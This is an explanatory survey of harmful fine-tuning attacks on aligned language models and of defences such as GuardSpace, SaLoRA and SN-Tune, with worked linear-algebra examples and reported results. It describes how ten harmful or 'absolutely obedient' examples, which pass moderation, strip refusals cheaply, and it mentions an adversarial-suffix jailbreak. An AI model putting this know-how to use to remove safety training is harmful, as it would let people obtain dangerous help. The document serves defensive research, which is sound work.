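# Keeping a language model safe when it is fine-tuned: constraining the training or repairing the weights afterwards

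## How fine-tuning weakens refusals, and the two points at which it can be countered

A developer first trains a large language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably refuse dangerous requests. Further training on instructions, human preferences and sample refusals produces the aligned model, the chat or "instruct" version that companies release, which helps with ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones. Fine-tuning trains the aligned model again on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a particular job, such as sorting customer messages or solving arithmetic problems. The provider (whoever supplies the aligned model, runs the fine-tuning service, or does both) wants the refusals to survive fine-tuning, but they often do not.

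Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers scored 5. After training on ten examples, which cost under 20 cents, 88.8% did. For Llama-2, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty. The ten-example run updated Llama-2's weights only five times.

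Screening the training data would not have been enough. Ten handwritten conversations that taught the models to act as an "absolutely obedient agent" contained nothing toxic and passed OpenAI's moderation tool, yet they raised the rate of worst-grade answers to as much as 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% in Llama-2. Ordinary harmless data did less damage, but one pass over Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers, still raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Qi and colleagues suggested, but did not test, two possible causes, which were forgetting of the safety training and a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless.

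Providers have since replaced both models, but the effect remains. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight newer chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using only harmless data. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and with between 53.5% and 84.4% after all its weights were trained on general instruction data.

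The effect on refusals depended heavily on the training data. In the runs that trained only small add-on matrices (the LoRA method described below) on the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 cases, while school mathematics and medical exam questions mostly left them within a few points of where they started. OLMo-2-13B was an exception, losing 23 to 35 points after training on the mathematics problems. Runs identical except for their random seed differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence. Fine-tuning can also reduce unsafe answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on school mathematics, and the share of their harmful prompts that it answered unsafely fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

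A few harmful examples in an otherwise ordinary dataset make the fine-tuned model much less safe. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics and varied the share of harmful examples. The model gave unsafe answers to 8.8% of harmful prompts after training on clean data, 40.8% when 5% of the examples were harmful, and 60.0% when 20% were. Its accuracy on the mathematics stayed between 22% and 27%, so a customer who checked only the task would not notice the loss of safety.

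### Measures and test tasks

Experiments usually measure both safety and task performance. The harmful score is the share of answers to harmful prompts that a judge, usually another model, marks as unsafe. Some papers, such as *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), call this same quantity the attack success rate. Others define attack success rate more crudely. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) counts an attack as successful when the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases, and also reports an average grade on the 1-to-5 scale. Percentages from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, and judges also make mistakes.

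Task accuracy, or fine-tuning accuracy, is the share of correct answers on test questions that were not in the training data. Papers reuse the same few tasks.

| Dataset | What the model has to do | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Label a sentence as positive or negative in tone | Accuracy |
| AG News | Assign a news item to a topic | Accuracy |
| GSM8K | Solve a school mathematics word problem | Accuracy of the final answer |
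| ARC | Answer a multiple-choice school science question | Accuracy |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no about a passage | Accuracy |
| Dialog Summary | Summarise a conversation | Word overlap with a reference summary |
| Alpaca, Dolly | Follow general instructions | No standard accuracy; some studies use a judge's rating of answer quality |

AdvBench and HarmBench are commonly used lists of harmful requests. Contaminated data is a task dataset with some harmful examples mixed in, and those examples often come from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and answers with safety labels.

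### What fine-tuning does to a layer

Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices, large tables of numbers. A weight matrix W with d rows and k columns multiplies a layer's input x, a list of k numbers, and gives an output Wx of d numbers. The input, also known as an activation, depends on the prompt and on everything the earlier layers have done to it. Fine-tuning adds an update ΔW to the matrix, and the layer then computes

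(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx.

The first term is what the aligned model would have produced from that input. The second is the entire change at this layer, and most methods in this field try to control it, directly or indirectly.

Many of them assume low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update:

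ΔW = BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k.

A LoRA adapter is a pair of matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the change to a weight matrix W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, the adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the aligned model. Anyone who holds the original weights can add BA to W after training, or subtract it again. A low rank does not in itself protect the model, since most of the weakened models that Cao and colleagues measured came from LoRA runs.

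The adapter's shape also shows that an update has an input side and an output side. The rows of A determine which input features have any effect, and the columns of B determine the directions in which the output can move.

To find the important directions in a matrix, researchers use the singular value decomposition. It writes any matrix M as

M = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a direction in the input, each uᵢ is the matching direction in the output, and the singular value σᵢ is the strength of the link between them. The singular values are listed from largest to smallest. (The V in this formula is standard notation and is unrelated to the alignment difference V, the aligned model's weights minus the base model's.) Keeping only the r strongest terms gives the rank-r matrix closest to the original.

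A subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions, like a flat plane through the origin in ordinary space. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, then

P = QQᵀ

is its projector. Multiplying a vector by P keeps the part that lies in the subspace and removes the rest, and doing it a second time changes nothing further. Multiplying by I − P, where I is the identity matrix, does the opposite and removes the part in the subspace. A safety subspace is one whose directions, in weights or activations, a researcher assumes to carry the model's safety behaviour. The mathematics supplies the projector once somebody has picked the directions. It cannot tell whether they were the right ones.

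The null space of a set of inputs consists of the directions those inputs do not use. Put a layer's inputs on a sample of harmful prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix X. If P projects onto their null space, then PX = 0, and so

(W + ΔW·P)X = WX.

The layer's output on those inputs stays the same whatever ΔW is. The construction that Zhang and colleagues use for harmful prompts comes from *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which developed it to correct single facts in a model without disturbing the others. X can have a hundred thousand columns, so the method uses the much smaller matrix XXᵀ, which has the same null space. It builds P from the eigenvectors of XXᵀ (for this kind of matrix, the same as its singular directions) that have an eigenvalue of zero. In practice eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues keep every direction whose eigenvalue is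 at most 0.01, which makes the protection approximate. A higher cut-off gives the update more directions to use but protects the inputs less.

### Multiplying on the input side or the output side

The order of multiplication matters when, for example, an update with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is multiplied by a projector P that keeps the second coordinate and sets the first to zero.

- On the input side, ΔW·P has rows (0, b) and (0, d). The first coordinate of the input no longer has any effect on the change.
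- On the output side, P·ΔW has rows (0, 0) and (c, d). Every input still counts, but the first coordinate of the output no longer moves.

Input-side projection therefore determines which inputs the update acts on. With a null-space projector, the update has no effect on the protected inputs and its full effect only on inputs that share no directions with them. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes, again for fact editing, that the projection weakens an intended edit when its input overlaps heavily with the protected ones. Harmful and harmless requests share a language and a chat format, so some overlap can be expected here too, and with it some weakening of what the model learns from the fine-tuning task.

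Output-side projection restricts the directions in which fine-tuning can change a layer's output, whatever the prompt. Outputs on harmful prompts still change, so safety depends on whether the allowed directions matter for refusing. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) finds the main directions of a layer's output on harmful prompts and removes them from the adapter's contribution during training. Hsu and colleagues wait until training is over and, in selected layers, keep only the part of the update that lies in a subspace built from the alignment difference. The two methods treat their safety subspaces in opposite ways because the subspaces represent different things. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) uses projectors on both the input and output sides.

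### One problem and two places to solve it

Underneath these differences lies a shared aim, which Zhang and colleagues write as a constrained optimisation. With f(x; W) for the response of a model with weights W to a prompt x, D for the task data and H for the set of harmful prompts, it reads:

minimise Loss(W + ΔW; D)
subject to ‖f(x; W + ΔW) − f(x; W)‖ ≤ ε for every x in H.

This means learning the task as well as possible while keeping the response to every harmful prompt within a small distance ε of the aligned model's. Nobody can solve this as written, because H contains every harmful request anyone might make. Methods therefore replace H with something manageable, such as a few hundred sample prompts or the alignment difference. The constraint also only preserves the aligned model's level of safety. Ministral-8B, one of the aligned models Cao and colleagues started from, already complied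 with 24.3% of harmful requests, and a fine-tune that met the condition perfectly would do the same.

On a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains an aligned model on it for some hundreds or thousands of small steps, and the finished model goes into use. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual setting, in which the customer controls only the data, some of which may be harmful, by intent or by accident. The provider controls the training procedure and whatever happens between training and release.

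That leaves two places to act once the data have arrived. A training-time constraint works while the steps are running, by blocking or penalising changes in directions thought to matter for safety. *Surgery* (2026) puts the filtering of harmful examples in this stage as well. A post-hoc repair leaves the training alone and changes the finished weights before release, either by projecting the update or by merging the model with a safer one. (Providers can also try to harden the aligned model before any customer arrives, which is a separate line of work.)

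Providers could instead repeat the safety training after each fine-tuning job, but Huang and colleagues say they do not usually consider this because it adds a cost to every request and risks undoing what the customer paid for. Mixing refusals into the customer's data is cheaper but only partly prevents the loss of safety. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers given the worst grade fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning.

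A constraint acts during training, so if it blocks one way of lowering the task loss, later steps can still lower it in another. However, whoever applies the constraint must control the training and set the rule before the update exists. A repair acts on a finished update, which the provider can inspect and measure first, and it can be applied to an adapter that someone else trained. But no further training follows to restore any task learning that the repair removes.

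## The case for constraining training: adapters that cannot change the response to harmful prompts

The main argument for constraining training is that the model may perform better on the fine-tuning task. Training under a constraint can partly compensate for what the constraint blocks. If a provider instead trains freely and removes the unwanted part of the weight change afterwards, the rest stays the same, even though it was tuned to work with the part that was removed.

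### A worked example with two parameters

Let an update consist of two numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), and let the task loss be

L(x) = ½(x − x*)ᵀH(x − x*), with H = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and x* = (1, 1).

The loss is zero at x*, and H determines how fast it rises away from that point. The off-diagonal 1s in H make the best value of x₁ depend on x₂. Training starts from the aligned model at (0, 0), where the loss is 2.5. The safety rule is x₂ = 0.

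Free training ends at (1, 1). Projecting that solution onto the rule sets x₂ to zero, which gives (1, 0) and a loss of 0.5. If training follows the rule from the start, only x₁ can move and the loss becomes x₁² − 3x₁ + 2.5. This is lowest at x₁ = 1.5, where it equals 0.25.

| Procedure | End point | Loss | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0% |
| Free training, no rule | (1, 1) | 0 | 100% |
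| Free training, then projection | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 80% |
| Training under the rule | (1.5, 0) | 0.25 | 90% |

Constrained training takes x₁ past 1, its value in the free solution, because the extra half unit compensates for the missing x₂. The same holds with more parameters. If x₁ and x₂ each stand for a whole group of coordinates, and H₁₁ and H₁₂ for the matching blocks of H, training under the rule ends at

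x₁ = x₁* + H₁₁⁻¹H₁₂x₂*,

while projection leaves x₁ at x₁*. The two coincide when H₁₂x₂* = 0. That happens if the free solution never used the blocked directions, or if blocked and allowed directions do not interact in the loss. With H = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], for instance, both procedures end at (1, 0) with a loss of 0.5.

When the training loss is quadratic in the weights, constrained training does at least as well on that loss as projection, because the projected solution is one of the points the constraint allows. In real networks, the curvature changes as the weights move and training stops after a set number of steps, so gradient descent can end at a higher loss than the projected solution. Even a lower training loss may not lead to more correct answers on new questions.

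The example has no bearing on safety, because both end points obey the rule equally well. If the customer's data contain harmful examples, the freedom that helps the model learn the task could also help it fit those examples in a way the rule does not block. A single cut after training does not allow this.

Only experiments can show how much a real network can still learn under a tight constraint. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) remove from every training update the components along the strongest 99% of a weight matrix's singular directions, on both the input and output sides. This leaves 41 free directions on each side of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on reasoning data from science, finance, pathology and medicine, and the constrained models matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on the new subjects. To achieve this, they recomputed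 the protected directions every ten steps, which opens new directions as training proceeds. Recomputing lowered scores on the model's older abilities by roughly 3 to 5 points compared with keeping the protected directions fixed.

Chavan and colleagues also tried a repair, which pulls a normally fine-tuned model's output probabilities back towards the original's. It recovered only part of the lost abilities and reduced the task gain. The two-parameter example predicts this pattern, but they measured general abilities such as coding and following instructions, not refusals, and their repair was not a projection.

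### How GuardSpace works

GuardSpace, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, applies the argument to refusals. It fixes a projector before training and builds it into the adapter. For each weight matrix W, the provider takes these steps:

1. Run a set of harmful prompts through the aligned model and record the layer's inputs. Every token contributes one column to the matrix X. Then compute C = XXᵀ, which is large in the directions that harmful prompts use heavily.
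2. Decompose the product WC into singular directions, WC = UΣVᵀ. Multiplying by C first means that the singular values rank the parts of W by how strongly they act on harmful prompts. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives W back: W = UΣVᵀC⁻¹.
3. Take the r components with the smallest singular values (128 in the main experiments) and split them into two thin matrices, B = Uᵣ√Σᵣ and A = √Σᵣ(VᵀC⁻¹)ᵣ. These are the adapter's starting values. An ordinary LoRA adapter starts with B at zero, whereas this one starts as a piece of W that matters little for harmful prompts.
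4. Decompose C itself, collect the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is zero as the columns of Q̂, and form the projector P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ.
5. Freeze W′ = W − BAP and let the layer compute (W′ + BAP)x. At the start this equals Wx, so the model behaves exactly as before. Then train A and B on the customer's data.

The projector removes every harmful input in the sample. If q is one of the columns of Q̂, then Cq = 0, so qᵀXXᵀq = 0. The left side is the squared length of Xᵀq, so Xᵀq must be zero as well, which means q is perpendicular to every column of X. Hence PX = 0. Write A* and B* for the adapter after training, and the layer's output on the harmful prompts is

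(W′ + B*A*P)X = W′X + B*A*(PX) = W′X.

The starting piece is also zero on these inputs because PX = 0, so W′X = WX − BA(PX) = WX. The layer's output on those prompts is therefore the same as in the aligned model, whatever the values of A and B.

This protection carries over from layer to layer. If the first layer's output on a harmful prompt has not changed, the second layer receives the input for which the provider built its projector, and so on to the top of the network. The model's probabilities for the first word of its answer therefore do not change. The guarantee is weaker for later words, because X contains only the tokens of the prompts, and the answer adds new tokens whose activations were not in the sample.

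Putting the projector P inside the layer also prevents Adam, the most common training algorithm, from undoing the constraint, because P multiplies BA after Adam has changed A and B. Another way to constrain training is to project the gradient, the direction of steepest change in the loss, before each step. Adam then rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, and the rescaled step can point back into the blocked directions. Chavan and colleagues measured this by training a small Qwen model for 60 steps on eight examples. With gradient projection, 69% of the total weight change still lay in directions they meant to protect, compared with 98% without any constraint. When they instead projected the step that Adam had produced, none of the change lay in those directions.

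Step 2 requires inverting C, but step 4 requires C to have zero eigenvalues, and a matrix with zero eigenvalues has no inverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a small positive amount to the diagonal of C until the inverse is accurate. This means the initialisation uses an altered C. By default, it also uses a different list of prompts from the projector.

### Which component protects the refusals

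Zhang and colleagues removed the components one at a time. They trained on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, and tested on unseen harmful prompts from BeaverTails. Each cell below gives the harmful score and then the task accuracy, both in per cent.

| Model and task | Plain LoRA | GuardSpace without the projector | GuardSpace without the special initialisation | Full GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
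| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 56.0 / 23.8 | 52.0 / 28.6 | 5.2 / 26.2 | 3.6 / 28.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AG News | 17.6 / 64.7 | 58.8 / 91.7 | 6.0 / 67.3 | 2.4 / 85.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 60.0 / 40.6 | 61.6 / 50.8 | 14.8 / 43.6 | 12.4 / 49.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, AG News | 54.8 / 87.1 | 57.6 / 90.2 | 16.4 / 86.6 | 11.6 / 88.3 |

Nearly all of the protection comes from the projector. Without it, the harmful score is above 50% in every setting, and on AG News with Llama-2 it is far higher than after plain LoRA. Starting the adapter from supposedly safety-irrelevant components does not keep it harmless once training changes it. The last column also shows that the projector lowers task accuracy by 0.6 to 6.1 points compared with the same adapter without it.

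The special initialisation lowers the harmful score by a further 1.6 to 4.8 points, but this effect is less certain. Every harmful score in the table is a multiple of 0.4, which is consistent with a test of 250 prompts. On a test of that size, the difference between 5.2% and 3.6% is four answers. Cao and colleagues found that changing only the random seed typically moved their scores by about 5 points.

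Initialisation appears to matter more for accuracy, but the size of the gain is doubtful for two reasons. Plain LoRA scores 64.7% on AG News with Llama-2 in this comparison but 84.3% in the main results of the same paper, although its harmful score is identical in both. The plain LoRA adapters also had rank 8, while GuardSpace's had rank 128, so some of the extra accuracy may come from having more trainable parameters.

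A separate test supports the claim that the weakest components of WC contribute little to the refusal behaviour. Zhang and colleagues deleted up to 1,024 of them from each matrix without any fine-tuning, and the model's attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a list of harmful requests, stayed between 1.8% and 5.2%. When they instead ranked the components of W by size alone and deleted the same number, the model refused far less often.

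They also replaced P with a random projector, and almost every attack then succeeded throughout training. They conclude that the null space itself provides the protection. The control is weaker evidence than it seems, because the random projector did much worse than no projector at all, which a lack of protection alone would not cause. They do not give the random projector's rank. A closer control would remove as many random directions as P removes.

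### How many prompts it takes, and whether the protection carries over

The projector needs a few hundred harmful prompts. With Llama-2 and GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues report a harmful score of 24.8% when they built P from 120 prompts, 4.4% with 220, 5.2% with 320, 4.0% with 420 and 3.6% with 520. Accuracy stayed between 26.8% and 28.2%, so the larger samples did not noticeably restrict what the model could learn. The choice of list made little difference. (The default list for P goes by the name RealToxicityPrompts, but the paper's link and citation both lead to SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model ought to refuse, and anyone repeating the work would need to know which one it was.)

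No sample contains every harmful prompt, so how well the method works depends on whether unseen harmful prompts activate directions similar to those the sampled prompts activate. Measurements suggest that they largely do. On 180 harmful BeaverTails prompts, the GuardSpace model's internal representations were an average distance of 1.74 from the original model's, compared with 9.71 after plain LoRA.

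In the other measurement, Zhang and colleagues built P from 520 prompts about gender and sexuality, race and nationality, and religion. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of hostile statements about groups of people. They tested the model on 340 ToxiGen prompts about disability. It gave unsafe output for 0.59% of them, the same rate as before fine-tuning, compared with 34.4% for plain LoRA. The subject was new, but the prompts came from the same collection and had the same form, so requests that were disguised or in another language would be a harder test.

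### What overlap costs

A small example shows how much a task can lose when its inputs overlap with the harmful ones. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and unconstrained training would give the update ΔW = [4, 3]. A harmful prompt produces the input (1, 0) and a task example produces (0.6, 0.8). The update changes the output by 4 on the harmful prompt and by 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 on the task example.

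The projector that protects the harmful prompt removes the first input coordinate, so ΔW·P = [0, 3]. The change on the harmful prompt falls from 4 to 0. The change on the task example falls from 4.8 to 2.4, so the layer loses half of what it had learned. If the provider applies P after training, that loss remains. If P is in place during training, later steps can raise the second entry from 3 to 6, which in this case restores the full change on the task example, 0.8 × 6 = 4.8.

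The retrained update [0, 6] is less safe than the projected update on some harmful prompts outside the sample, because the larger entry that restored task performance also acts on every other input with a nonzero second coordinate. For a harmful prompt with input (0.8, 0.6), the free update moves the output by 5.0, the projected update by 1.8 and the retrained update by 3.6, so retraining is still safer than free training. For an unseen harmful input of (0, 1), the retrained update is the least safe of the three, moving the output by 6 while the other two move it by 3.

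The more a task input overlaps with the harmful one, the larger the compensation has to be. For a task input of (0.99, 0.14), which points almost the same way as the harmful one, the second entry would have to reach about 34. If the task input lies entirely in the protected directions, P removes it, and no amount of training can make this layer's adapter respond to it. The small accuracy losses in the GuardSpace experiments suggest that grade-school sums and news topics are far from this extreme. Inputs from a customer whose legitimate work sounds like misuse, such as a poison-control service or a security firm, might be much closer to it, and none of the four tasks in the experiments resembles such work.

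Li and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect some overlap. They suppose that part of each weight matrix, W_S, carries the safety behaviour, and that ordinary prompts activate it too. If this activation is larger than γ, the overlap between W_S and the gradient of the task loss exceeds γ times the smallest singular value of the loss's gradient with respect to the layer's output. Training on harmless data then has to disturb the safety weights. The bound can be very loose, because that singular value may be close to zero, but it fits the finding that harmless data can weaken refusals.

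### Whether an exact null space exists

A nonzero P can satisfy PX = 0 only if there are directions that no token in the sampled prompts uses. A layer of Llama-2-7B typically has 4,096 inputs. If prompts average 20 tokens, 520 prompts give X 10,400 columns. If 4,096 of those columns were independent, P would be zero and the adapter could learn nothing. The adapters did learn, so either the activations occupy far fewer directions than their number suggests or P contains directions that harmful prompts use slightly.

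The second explanation almost certainly applies. Fang and colleagues count eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero in AlphaEdit, the source of GuardSpace's projector. *EvoEdit* (2025), another method for correcting facts in a model, suggests a threshold of the same size. *Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme* (2025) uses a fixed number of directions instead of a threshold, taking those with the smallest singular values, however large these are. Zhang and colleagues write "zero" in their equations and "≈ 0" in their diagram, and give no number.

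With a threshold, the guarantee becomes a bound. Let D = B*A* − BA be what training has added to the adapter. Then

‖D·P·X‖² ≤ ‖D‖² × (sum of the eigenvalues of C in the directions that P keeps),

where ‖D‖ is the largest singular value of D and the left side adds up the squared changes over all the harmful tokens. The bound is zero only if all those eigenvalues are zero. Otherwise it grows with the square of the update, so long training or heavy compensation for overlap can wear the protection down even on the sampled prompts.

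When Zhang and colleagues raised the adapter's rank to 1,024, the harmful score jumped, though it had stayed low at ranks from 128 to 512. An exact null space would have protected the sampled prompts at any rank, so the adapter must have changed the responses to the sampled prompts, to harmful prompts outside the sample, or to both.

Adding prompts also makes a fixed threshold block more directions, because C is a sum over tokens, not an average, and its eigenvalues grow with each prompt. At 20 tokens a prompt, 120 prompts supply only 2,400 columns, so C has an exact null space of at least 1,696 directions. Yet GuardSpace protected worst in this setting. Covering more of what harmful prompts have in common seems to matter more than protecting a small sample perfectly.

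Work on fact editing shows that a badly chosen threshold can leave the projector with almost no effect. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined AlphaEdit's projector in Llama-3-8B-Instruct at its default threshold. Only a few dozen directions exceeded the threshold, so P was almost the identity matrix and removed next to nothing. Switching P off barely changed the results, because most of the stability came from a separate penalty on the size of the update. Lowering the threshold made P remove more, which preserved unrelated facts better, but the new facts took hold less often because the removed directions also carried information that the edits needed.

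GuardSpace's projector clearly helps, since the harmful score is 52.0% without it. It is unclear from the published description whether preserving refusals requires blocking a few dozen directions or thousands. A provider would have to tune the threshold on its own model, checking both safety and task accuracy.

### SaLoRA: protecting output directions

SaLoRA, from Li and colleagues, also fixes a matrix before training, but places it on the output side of the adapter. The researchers first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to distinguish harmful prompts and their refusals from ordinary exchanges in Llama-2-7B-Chat. After LoRA fine-tuning, the same probes lost more than 10% of their accuracy at each layer. The researchers inferred that fine-tuning had moved the features that normally trigger a refusal, and designed SaLoRA to hold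 those features in place.

Ideally, whatever the adapter adds on harmful inputs would be perpendicular to the layer's original output on them. Nobody can solve for this in advance, because the adapter's final values are unknown until training is over. Li and colleagues therefore minimise a quantity that does not depend on them. They collect the layer's inputs X_h on harmful prompts with safe answers, compute the outputs WX_h, and take the 32 strongest output directions as the columns of U. The safety module is the fixed matrix

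S = I − UUᵀ,

and the layer computes (W′ + S·BA)x. S removes from the adapter's contribution anything that lies along those 32 directions. The looser objective still limits the original one, because the remaining overlap can be no larger than the size of the adapter's change times the size of SWX_h, the part of the original output that the 32 directions miss.

SaLoRA chooses the adapter's starting values to suit the customer's task. Li and colleagues record the layer's inputs on some of the fine-tuning data and find the output directions that the task uses most. They then start BA as the r strongest singular terms of W, restricted to those directions, and set W′ = W − S·BA so that the model initially behaves as before. GuardSpace instead starts its adapter from the components that matter least for harmful prompts.

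SaLoRA needs its special initialisation. When Li and colleagues replaced it with LoRA's usual one, SaLoRA's average accuracy on commonsense questions fell below plain LoRA's. They suggest that the module interferes with the gradients and slows convergence. The two-parameter example does not capture this effect because it assumes that training always reaches the best allowed point. With GuardSpace's projector but not its special initialisation, accuracy was at least as high as plain LoRA's, except on AG News with Mistral, where it was half a point lower.

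The two methods guarantee different things:

| | GuardSpace | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the adapter's contribution | BA·P | S·BA |
| What cannot change | The whole output, on the sampled harmful prompts | 32 directions of the adapter's output, on every prompt |
| What can still change | Outputs on all other prompts, to the extent that they use unprotected input directions | All other output directions, on harmful prompts too |
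| What safety then depends on | New harmful prompts using the same input directions as the sample | The 32 directions carrying what the model needs in order to refuse |

Suppose a layer's original output on a harmful prompt is (10, 0), and the unconstrained adapter would add (3, 4). GuardSpace keeps the output at (10, 0) if the prompt was in its sample. SaLoRA protects only the first coordinate, so the output becomes (10, 4). A later layer that uses only the first coordinate would be unaffected, but one that adds the two would get 14 instead of 10.

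SaLoRA's guarantee is exact and covers harmful prompts that nobody sampled, but it does not carry over from layer to layer. The extra 4 becomes part of the next layer's input, and that layer's frozen weights may turn it into a change along one of their own protected directions. GuardSpace's guarantee would carry over if its null space were exact.

SaLoRA kept most of the models' refusals in Li and colleagues' main experiment. They fine-tuned four models on Alpaca, with no harmful examples, and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the answers to AdvBench prompts. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for adapters of rank 16 and rank 32.

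| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA (rank 16 / 32) | SaLoRA (rank 16 / 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 23.7 / 31.7 | 3.5 / 4.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0 | 15.7 / 13.8 | 2.9 / 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 11.7 / 8.7 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8 | 82.5 / 71.7 | 31.7 / 36.5 |

Probes trained on the original Llama-2 also worked about as well on the SaLoRA model as on the original, which is what the module was meant to achieve. Llama-3.1 with SaLoRA was about as resistant as the original model to an automatically generated 128-token string that tricks models into complying.

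Mistral became safer than before fine-tuning, which a method that only preserved existing behaviour could not achieve. Li and colleagues guess that the protected features gained influence as others weakened. They tested on the 30% of AdvBench that they had not used to build the module, so these results show little about other kinds of harmful request.

Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on 15,000 commonsense questions and tested on eight sets of such questions. Average accuracy was 62.9% with SaLoRA and 59.2% with LoRA at rank 16, 62.3% and 60.5% at rank 32, and 65.7% and 62.8% at rank 64. Unsafe answers stayed at or below 1.4% with SaLoRA, against 5.8% to 8.5% with LoRA. Much of the gain in accuracy comes from a single test, HellaSwag, in which the model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage. At rank 32, the other seven tests average 64.4% for SaLoRA and 64.7% for LoRA. SaLoRA evidently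 did not harm task performance, but there is little evidence that it improves it in general.

When Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce SaLoRA, it did worse than every other method they tested, and they left it out of their comparison without giving figures. Their training data contained 10% harmful examples, whereas Li and colleagues had used none, so the method may fail when the customer's data train the model not to refuse. The poor results could also have come from an error in the reproduction or from unsuitable settings.

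## Other training-time constraints: frozen weights, penalties and filtered gradients

GuardSpace and SaLoRA impose hard constraints. Each builds a fixed matrix into the adapter that blocks certain directions, so the adapter's contribution can't move in those directions, whatever the training data. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the training loss for moving in unwanted directions, and training still moves in them whenever that lowers the task loss by more than the penalty.

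In the two-parameter example used earlier, the safety rule was x₂ = 0. If a penalty of λx₂² replaces the rule, training ends at x₂ = 1/(1 + 4λ) and x₁ = 1.5 − x₂/2, so x₂ gets closer to 0 as λ grows but never reaches it.

| Constraint | End point | Task loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | (1.14, 0.71) | 0.02 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | (1.40, 0.20) | 0.16 |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | (1.49, 0.02) | 0.24 |
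| Hard rule, x₂ = 0 | (1.50, 0) | 0.25 |

A penalty's effectiveness also depends on the data. If the task loss were ten times as steep, a penalty with λ = 1 would act like one with λ = 0.1, and x₂ would end at 0.71 instead of 0.20. The hard rule would still keep x₂ at zero. A provider that chooses λ using clean data may therefore find the penalty too weak when a customer's data produce large gradients towards harmful answers.

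### Freezing the weights that matter for refusing

The simplest hard constraint is to find the weights that produce refusals and leave them out of training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, searched for these weights one neuron at a time, defining a neuron as a single row or column of a weight matrix. They switched off each neuron, measured how much the layer's output changed on harmful requests, and selected the neurons whose effect exceeded a threshold on every request in their sample. These safety neurons held less than 1% of the parameters. Switching off about 0.5% of the neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the average attack success rate from 4.2% to 87.2%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised it only to 6.0%.

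Their method, SN-Tune, hardens the aligned model before the customer's data arrive. It trains only the safety neurons, on about 50 documents in which the model refuses a harmful request, and freezes everything else. The fine-tuning that follows can change any weight, although later work has described SN-Tune as freezing the safety neurons during that stage.

Little of the hardening survived that training. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmful score of 41.0% without SN-Tune and 38.0% with it. A variant, RSN-Tune, strengthens only the safety neurons that the model does not also use for ordinary text, on the theory that fine-tuning will disturb them less. It lowered the score to 26.0% and left task accuracy almost unchanged.

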